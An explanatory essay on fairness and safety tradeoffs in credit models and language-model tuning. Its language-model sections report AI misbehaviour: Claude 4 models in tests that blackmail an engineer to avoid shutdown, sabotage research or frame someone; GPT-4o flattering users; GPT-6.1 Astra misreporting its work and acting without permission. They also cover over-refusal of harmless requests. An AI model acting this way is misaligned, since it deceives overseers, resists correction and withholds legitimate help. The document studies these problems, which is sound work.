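If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, the approval ratio is 0.85. The monitor looked for a better model whenever a group's ratio was below 0.90, which happened only for Black applicants. It tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, retrained the model on each, and recorded the error and approval ratios.

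| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |
| Ability to identify defaulters | Same as Upstart's model | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer people who repay |
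| Would the monitor have recommended it? | Probably | No |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so its revenue would have risen with either model while its partners' profits fell. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. The monitor thought this was false, because the existing model seemed to predict too many defaults. Outsiders can't judge how serious a 4.8-point increase in error is, because the measure's definition and usual size are confidential.

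### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The monitor and Upstart could not agree on whether a model like Model 2 was accurate enough. Upstart estimates its model's error by cross-validation. It divides the data into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The monitor used five parts and calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points, so on fresh data of the same kind, the average would land within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor proposed treating any less discriminatory model within that range as good enough, because Upstart had accepted the same uncertainty when it deployed its own model.

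Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same parts of the data, as it does when deciding whether to update its model. It makes at least 15 such comparisons and tests whether the average difference is above zero. Upstart argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound, and that the company needed the most accurate predictions possible because it depends on money from lenders and investors.

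Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than the other. Both models' errors may vary by 10 points between samples even though one model beats the other by 5 points every time, and a paired comparison would detect that consistent gap. But the comparison doesn't show whether the gap matters. With enough data, Upstart could detect a trivial loss and reject the fairer model because of it. Alternatives will usually score a little worse, because developers chose the existing model for its score on that measure. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), warns that testing under such a strict rule could become "window-dressing".

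The monitor's rule has the opposite weakness, because a lender could widen the margin by testing less. With 15 test results instead of five, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just pass.

It would be better to agree on an acceptable loss before the search begins, based on its practical consequences. According to the 2022 report, some lenders already set a fixed limit, such as a 5% fall in their usual accuracy measure, because they would not rebuild a model over a smaller fall. Upstart generally updates its model only if the update will reduce the error by at least one point, since updates cost money. That makes it hard to argue that a loss of half a point is unacceptable.

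The monitor also checked whether a difference in error would last over time. It trained a standard model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the standard model on two of the five parts of the 2019 data.

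This suggests that a small advantage in testing may disappear in use, but the evidence is weak. The monitor used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so information about the later loans influenced the fairer model. The monitor also tested a single XGBoost model instead of Upstart's full system, and had no repayment data for people Upstart had refused.

Upstart had replaced the model by the time the monitor finished its analysis, so nobody ever used Model 2. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It rejected the accuracy margin, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart said its own approach could also reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify.

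### The law in late 2026

The CFPB has since removed much of the federal pressure to make such searches. On April 22, 2026, it published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as largely unchanged from the November 2025 proposal. Effective July 21, the rule removed the "effects test", a provision on disparate impact that NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces to 1977. The bureau holds that ECOA prohibits intentional discrimination but does not cover disparate impact.

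Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in one, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), include BLDS, a consulting firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that both sides have until January 12, 2027 to finish filing their arguments. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

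Lenders must follow the new rule for now, but KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that it leaves other disparate-impact laws unchanged, including state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A company that makes personal loans nationwide, as Upstart's partners do, may therefore still have reason to look for a fairer model.

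The new rule also limits special purpose credit programs, an option Upstart had proposed during the dispute. These programs offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups, so a lender can help them without changing its main model. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a summary by Greenberg Traurig, lists new conditions on these programs, the end of the effects test, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. US lenders must still give refused applicants reasons, so they still have that motive for constraining their models.

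European lenders must also be able to explain their models. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso note that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. Koklev adds that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated credit decisions. Neither law requires monotonicity constraints, but they make it easier for lenders to give explanations that make sense to applicants.

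## Tuning a language model for safety and measuring what it costs

A chatbot has no named input for danger that its developers could constrain, as a lender can constrain debt in a credit model so that owing more never improves an applicant's score. The developers have to rely on further training instead, which can change how the chatbot answers everything else.

### How safety training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects N requests, writes or generates a good response to each, and adjusts the weights to minimize

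−(1/N) Σ log P(response | request),

where P is the probability the model gives to the example response. For a harmful request, the example is a refusal. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so their examples include the working too.

Developers can also train a model by rewarding its good responses. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one request and a second program scores them. Each response's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is safe and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the safe one has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the safe response more likely and the others less likely. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of responses and makes the one a rater preferred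 more likely. Both methods depend on rewarding the right behavior, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Reward training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, and a refusal earns 1 point while any other response earns 0. Training then maximizes the objective by multiplying the odds of refusal by e^(1/β). The model would refuse 99.6% of the time with β at 0.1, about 60% with β at 0.2, and less than 3% with β at 1. A high β, which means a strong penalty, therefore preserves the original model's unsafe behavior along with its abilities.

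Safety tuning can lower general ability because the same weights process questions about nerve agents and questions about algebra. Training on short refusals may also teach a reasoning model to end its reasoning too soon, and training on examples written by another model may change the reasoning style it learned for solving problems.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT models scored worse on some reading and translation tests after training on human feedback, and called this an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original training text back in reversed much of the decline.

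### The safety tax in reasoning models

Losses were larger for reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chatbot model. They compared the effects of fine-tuning it on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe responses, making five passes through the data. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every response begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each response contains a long chain of reasoning about the specific request.

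The researchers then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions, used another program to count the harmful answers, and gave each model three reasoning tests.

| | Qwen-32B-instruct | s1.1-32B | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
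| MATH500 (maths problems) | 65.2% | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| Average accuracy | 40.8% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Some of these differences are based on few questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is three problems.

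Two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-instruct also lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, one of them, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point. The other, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain suited DeepSeek32B because a DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses.

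One of the "harmful" questions in the paper asks for the f-word in Spanish. The original s1.1-32B reasoned for more than 700 words and found a correct answer. After SafeChain training, it reasoned more briefly and wrongly concluded that no such word exists. After DirectRefusal training, it declined to answer. One example can't show that shorter reasoning caused the lost accuracy. But the answer is in any dictionary of slang, so part of the measured gain in safety may be over-refusal.

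### Why SafeChain's creators found no tax

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion in *SafeChain*, the paper that introduced the dataset. They trained two smaller reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on all 40,000 examples and gave them three maths tests and three coding tests. Average accuracy across the six tests rose from 53.6% to 58.2% for R1-7B and from 48.5% to 54.3% for R1-8B. Some individual scores fell, however. On AIME, R1-7B dropped from 40% to 33%, while R1-8B rose from 17% to 43%.

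R1-7B gained most on HumanEval, a coding test, where its score rose from 39% to 63%. But the score rose almost as much, to 62%, when Jiang and colleagues trained the model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests. GPT-3.5 is an older model that does not produce long reasoning, and training on its answers lowered R1-7B's score on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, from 39% to 15%. Something incidental, such as the format of R1-7B's answers, had probably lowered its original HumanEval score.

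The two teams also used the data differently. More than half of SafeChain's 40,000 requests are harmless, but Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful ones. A DeepSeek R1 model wrote the responses, and Jiang and colleagues trained other models from the R1 family, so the examples already resembled those models' reasoning.

They also improved safety less. The share of safe responses to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36% to 53% for R1-7B and from 47% to 62% for R1-8B, while GPT-3.5's answers raised both above 95%. A method may lower benchmark scores less just because it changes the model's behavior less.

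### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording causes the damage, a developer could ask the model to rewrite the safety examples before training on them. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues did this with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*. They prompted s1.1-7B to restate each example's reasoning in its own words and then, separately, to restate the answer naturally. They kept the original text if a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or contained commentary on the task instead of a restatement.

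Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its scores after training on the original and rewritten versions of three safety datasets.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original → rewritten | Safe responses, original → rewritten | Accuracy still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 99.5% → 96.3% | 9.1 points |
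| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 98.4% → 98.1% | 13.7 points |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 98.4% → 98.4% | 15.5 points |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss on two datasets but little on STAR-1. It also helped a 32-billion-parameter version of the model trained on DirectRefusal, whose accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original data but only to 60.1% with the rewritten data. However, the rewritten data gave slightly weaker protection. The larger model responded safely to disguised harmful requests 82% of the time, compared with 92% after training on the original data.

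The drop in accuracy is probably not all due to lost knowledge. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the smaller model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

In one further experiment, safety training did not lower the model's reasoning score. Xie and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. The model then averaged 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly above its starting score, and responded safely to 98.7% of harmful requests. But the same procedure with the original data left the safety score unchanged at 38.3%. It is odd for rewording alone to make so large a difference, and the result needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

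### Keeping safety updates away from general skills

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave the examples alone and restrict which changes training can make. Their method, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, relies on a fact about matrices. A layer of a language model multiplies its input k, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. If training adds a change Δ to the weights, the output becomes

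(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk.

When Δk = 0, the layer handles that input exactly as before. The method looks for changes that meet this condition on general tasks but can still alter responses to harmful requests.

1. Run 1,000 prompts on common sense, maths and coding through the original model, and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. These are directions in the space of possible inputs, and each one's eigenvalue measures how heavily the general prompts use it.
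3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, which the general prompts barely use, as the columns of a matrix U.
4. At every training step, multiply the proposed safety update by UUᵀ, which removes the part that would affect the general prompts.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and general prompts use only the first. Safety training would add 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second, and the projection changes these additions to 0 and 4. The output for a maths prompt with inputs (5, 0) then stays the same, whereas it would have shifted by 15 without the projection. The output for a harmful request with inputs (1, 2) still shifts by 8, compared with 11 without the projection.

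Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse. They drop the KL penalty because the projection already protects general ability. In their comparison, GRPO without the penalty made models safe but reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but left the models less safe.

One paper tested a new method by training two open models on 11,000 safety examples. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful responses fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. None of its seven general scores dropped by more than 0.04 points. A rival method, W-DOOR, made the same model about as safe on those two sets but cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, from 82% to 58%. Llama3-8B-Instruct lost more with the new method. Its score for following instructions fell from 96.2%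 to 93.2%, slightly more than the 2.67 points that the paper's text gives as the maximum drop.

### Is the tax avoidable?

Much of the loss in benchmark scores from safety tuning depends on the training method. Xie and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in different ways. The resulting versions all responded safely more than 96% of the time, but their reasoning scores ranged from 18.5% to 59.2%. A developer who reports that safety tuning lowered scores by 30 points has probably used a poor method.

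If safety tuning makes a language model worse at algebra, that loss is a side effect, and the developer should look for a less damaging way to teach the same refusals before accepting it. When an editor removes the asthma term from a pneumonia model, the drop in score is part of the correction itself.

The evidence that the tax can fall to zero is weaker. Niu and colleagues started with models that already refused most harmful requests, while s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60% of them and so had much more unsafe behavior to remove. They also drew the maths prompts for their projection from GSM8K, which was one of their tests. Scores on harder maths and coding also held up, so this overlap can't explain the whole result, but the method protects only skills that resemble those in its sample. When they enlarged the sample from 500 prompts to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined,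 so choosing how many skills to protect still involves a tradeoff.

All four studies measured general ability mostly with maths, coding and exam questions. A model could answer all of these correctly and still be less useful to a toxicologist or a crime novelist, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal can be severe in models that look very safe. Xie and colleagues tested theirs on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording. The original model refused none of them. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half, often with a stock phrase it had learned from the examples. Training instead on R1-ACT, whose examples teach the model to judge whether a request is harmful before responding, lowered the rate to 19%. When they trained on only ten R1-ACT examples, all with harmful requests, the model refused 56%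 of the harmless requests in XSTest. Those ten examples still raised safe responses from 38% to 88%, so a developer who checked only the safety score would have missed the over-refusal.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces the problem to the statement in training responses that the model won't help. A typical refusal also includes a rationale. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and only rarely made the model less safe. This fits the R1-ACT result, since in both cases the model learns more than a phrase to repeat.

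Models that refuse more harmless requests don't tend to be safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". The over-refusal rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests, so a developer can't cite a high refusal rate as evidence of safety. But this doesn't show that any one developer could reduce refusals without making its model less safe, because the 21 models differ in many other ways.

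A product can also reject many harmless requests even when its model refuses few. Companies often run a classifier, a separate program that blocks suspicious requests before or while the model responds. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of harmless requests, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the over-refusal, and retraining the model would not fix that share.

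### A better score without a safer model

Safety scores can mislead as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

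The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

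The training nearly eliminated the misbehavior in the test, but separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations showed no comparable reduction. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had used this kind of data to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

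A different dataset improved both measures. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to misbehave. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and it did best overall in the audits for misbehavior. Response quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

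The audits are imperfect, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out dangerous behavior in untested situations. Still, the comparison gives developers a practical rule, which is to keep at least one safety test that does not resemble the training data. If a model loses general ability and improves only on a test that resembles its training data, the developer may have given up that ability for little gain in safety.

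### Claude Fable 5 and a cost outside the weights

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and restrict who can use the model and for what. Anthropic did this on June 9, 2026, when it released one model under two names: Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organizations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5, with additional classifiers, for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered a model of this class too dangerous for general release.

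Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic says it tuned the classifiers cautiously to launch sooner, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A programmer might never notice them, but most requests about biology and chemistry go to the weaker model, so a biologist would rarely get the model they had chosen.

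Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, states that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 still led an independent index of model ability by four points with the switching turned on.

The usual measure of over-refusal barely reflects this downside. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests, but a request that Opus 4.8 answers instead doesn't count as a refusal. Developers who connect to the model directly may see more of the downside, because the system blocks their flagged requests unless they have set up a fallback.

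The benefit was large in the one area where Anthropic published a direct comparison. An automated attacker built from an earlier Claude model tried to get help with short hacking tasks. It completed 57% of them using Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, but only 5% using Fable 5. In a brief trial, the UK government's AI Security Institute still made progress toward a general way around the safeguards.

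Routing avoids the safety tax on unrelated skills because it doesn't change the weights the model uses for skills such as algebra. Anthropic can also loosen a classifier without retraining the model, or remove it for approved biologists. But the dangerous abilities remain in the weights, and Anthropic judges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the biological ones, for instance by stealing the model. Training that truly removed those abilities would keep a thief from getting them, but approved users would lose them too.

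The case for blocking help with cyberattacks is that they harm other people. The classifier against copying may also prevent harm, because a copied model could lack safeguards, but it protects Anthropic from competitors too.

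## Choosing between language model releases when experts and metrics disagree

Developers often finish training with several versions of a language model and have to choose which to release. They rely mostly on benchmarks and user trials. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did well in both, although some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within a week.

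### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI improves its chat models by testing many small training changes separately and then combining the promising ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, the company had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

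Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model at length, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it.

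OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each chat. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

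For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They learned that staff had narrowed many candidate models to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and that the A/B test favored one called HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The article gives no figure for this advantage. The share of users who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure at the company.

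The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled experts who had already identified the problem.

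Users' preference for HH was probably real rather than noise. The teams that investigated afterwards concluded that their training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and that users liked flattery. HH would therefore have won a larger A/B test too, just as the asthma pattern would have appeared in a larger set of hospital records.

Withdrawing HH solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

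OpenAI also changed its release rules. It promised to treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Commenting on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison called letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks the "biggest miss" (Willison, 2025). The new rules address that mistake, but OpenAI didn't name a person or team with the power to stop a launch.

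### Clinicians as graders

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, which flattered users less, the default model, and in October it released another update that clinicians helped shape.

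OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses for three kinds of conversation and had outside experts review them. Some clinicians wrote ideal responses, and others rated the models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations was desirable. A program also graded answers to more than 1,000 test conversations of each kind, and OpenAI estimated how much responses changed in real use.

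| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Program: acceptable answers, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Real use: estimated fall in undesired answers since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The clinicians' ratings showed less improvement than the automated test. In the automated test, undesired answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. The clinicians found a drop of 39%, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which outside experts considered less safe than GPT-5. One set of conversations may have been harder than the other, but OpenAI also used the same guides to train the new model and to define a good answer in the automated test, which would favor the new model.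 The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although OpenAI doesn't report whether they knew which model had written each answer.

Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of answers, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. How much better than chance this is depends on how many answers were bad. If half were bad, two people rating at random in the same proportions would agree 50% of the time. If only a fifth were bad, they would agree 68% of the time. One clinician's verdict on one answer is therefore a weak reason to block a release, but hundreds of ratings can still show that one model is safer than another.

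OpenAI published no figures on whether users liked the safer answers less. Indirect evidence suggests that some did. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley also mentioned unusually strong competition, so the memo doesn't show how much of the problem came from the safety changes.

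OpenAI did check whether a later safety change affected everyday chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the safety changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. This is encouraging, but the notes matter only in rare conversations, whereas a less flattering personality affects every chat.

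GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to give up a popular model. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, it explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Officials said in internal meetings that another reason was the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Staff had credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have liked to keep the model, because by February 2026 only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

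### Why a user trial can miss serious harm

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 70 people in an A/B test that gives a new version to 100,000. If the new version upset all 70 so badly that they stopped using it, the share of users who returned would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. That is smaller than the difference chance alone would typically produce between two groups of 100,000, which is about 0.2 points if half of all users return on a given day.

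A model version that deepened users' delusions might make those users return more often, which would count as a benefit in a test that measures return visits. Experts who know what a delusional conversation looks like can find the problem by reading a few dozen chats. Their judgement is therefore most useful when the possible harm is rare, or when it makes people use the product more.

### Holding back a stronger model

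Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026, shortly before its planned October launch. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This time the researchers who objected could point to poor scores on safety tests, so OpenAI had to weigh one set of measurements against another.

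In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The model scored far above the company's previous best on many benchmarks, and Anthropic rated it the best-aligned model it had trained on nearly every available measure. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require this restriction. The company held off general sales of a model of this class for two months, until it released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards. In the meantime, it sold Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model whose hacking skills it had experimented with reducing during training.

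OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 under its preparedness framework, a written policy on severe risks. After internal tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company risked releasing models later than Anthropic while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

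Anthropic later delayed training a model without citing a particular fault. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Since the model is not yet trained, Anthropic is giving up time rather than a known score. In February, when it weakened an earlier promise to pause, the company had argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones continue.

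Governments can also stop a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). After weeks of waiting, OpenAI prepared to launch it in July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until July 1 because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

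Outside advisers usually have less power. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI kept developing an "adult mode" for erotic chats despite the reservations of its eight-member council on well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the council unanimously opposed the plan, but OpenAI put it on hold only after employees and investors objected too. By then, the company's age check had also been measured misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults.

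### Who may block a release, and on what evidence

A developer should name the people who can block a release before anyone knows which version will win. This group should include someone who works closely with the models and someone responsible for safety, and neither should be judged on how many people use the product. Anyone who overrules them should have to answer their objection in writing. Advice alone is easy to set aside when a launch date is near, as OpenAI's testers and its well-being council both found.

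The evidence required may depend on what the developer can measure. If a good test exists, the developer can set a limit in advance and block any version that fails. If none exists, testers should write down their objections separately, with examples, and say who might be harmed. Three testers who independently save examples of the same fault provide much stronger evidence than three who agree in a meeting that a model feels wrong.

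An objection without a number should normally lead to a short delay while staff investigate it. Suppose a two-week delay would cost users benefits worth V, and a release would do harm worth H if the testers are right, which has probability p. The delay is worthwhile if

p × H > V.

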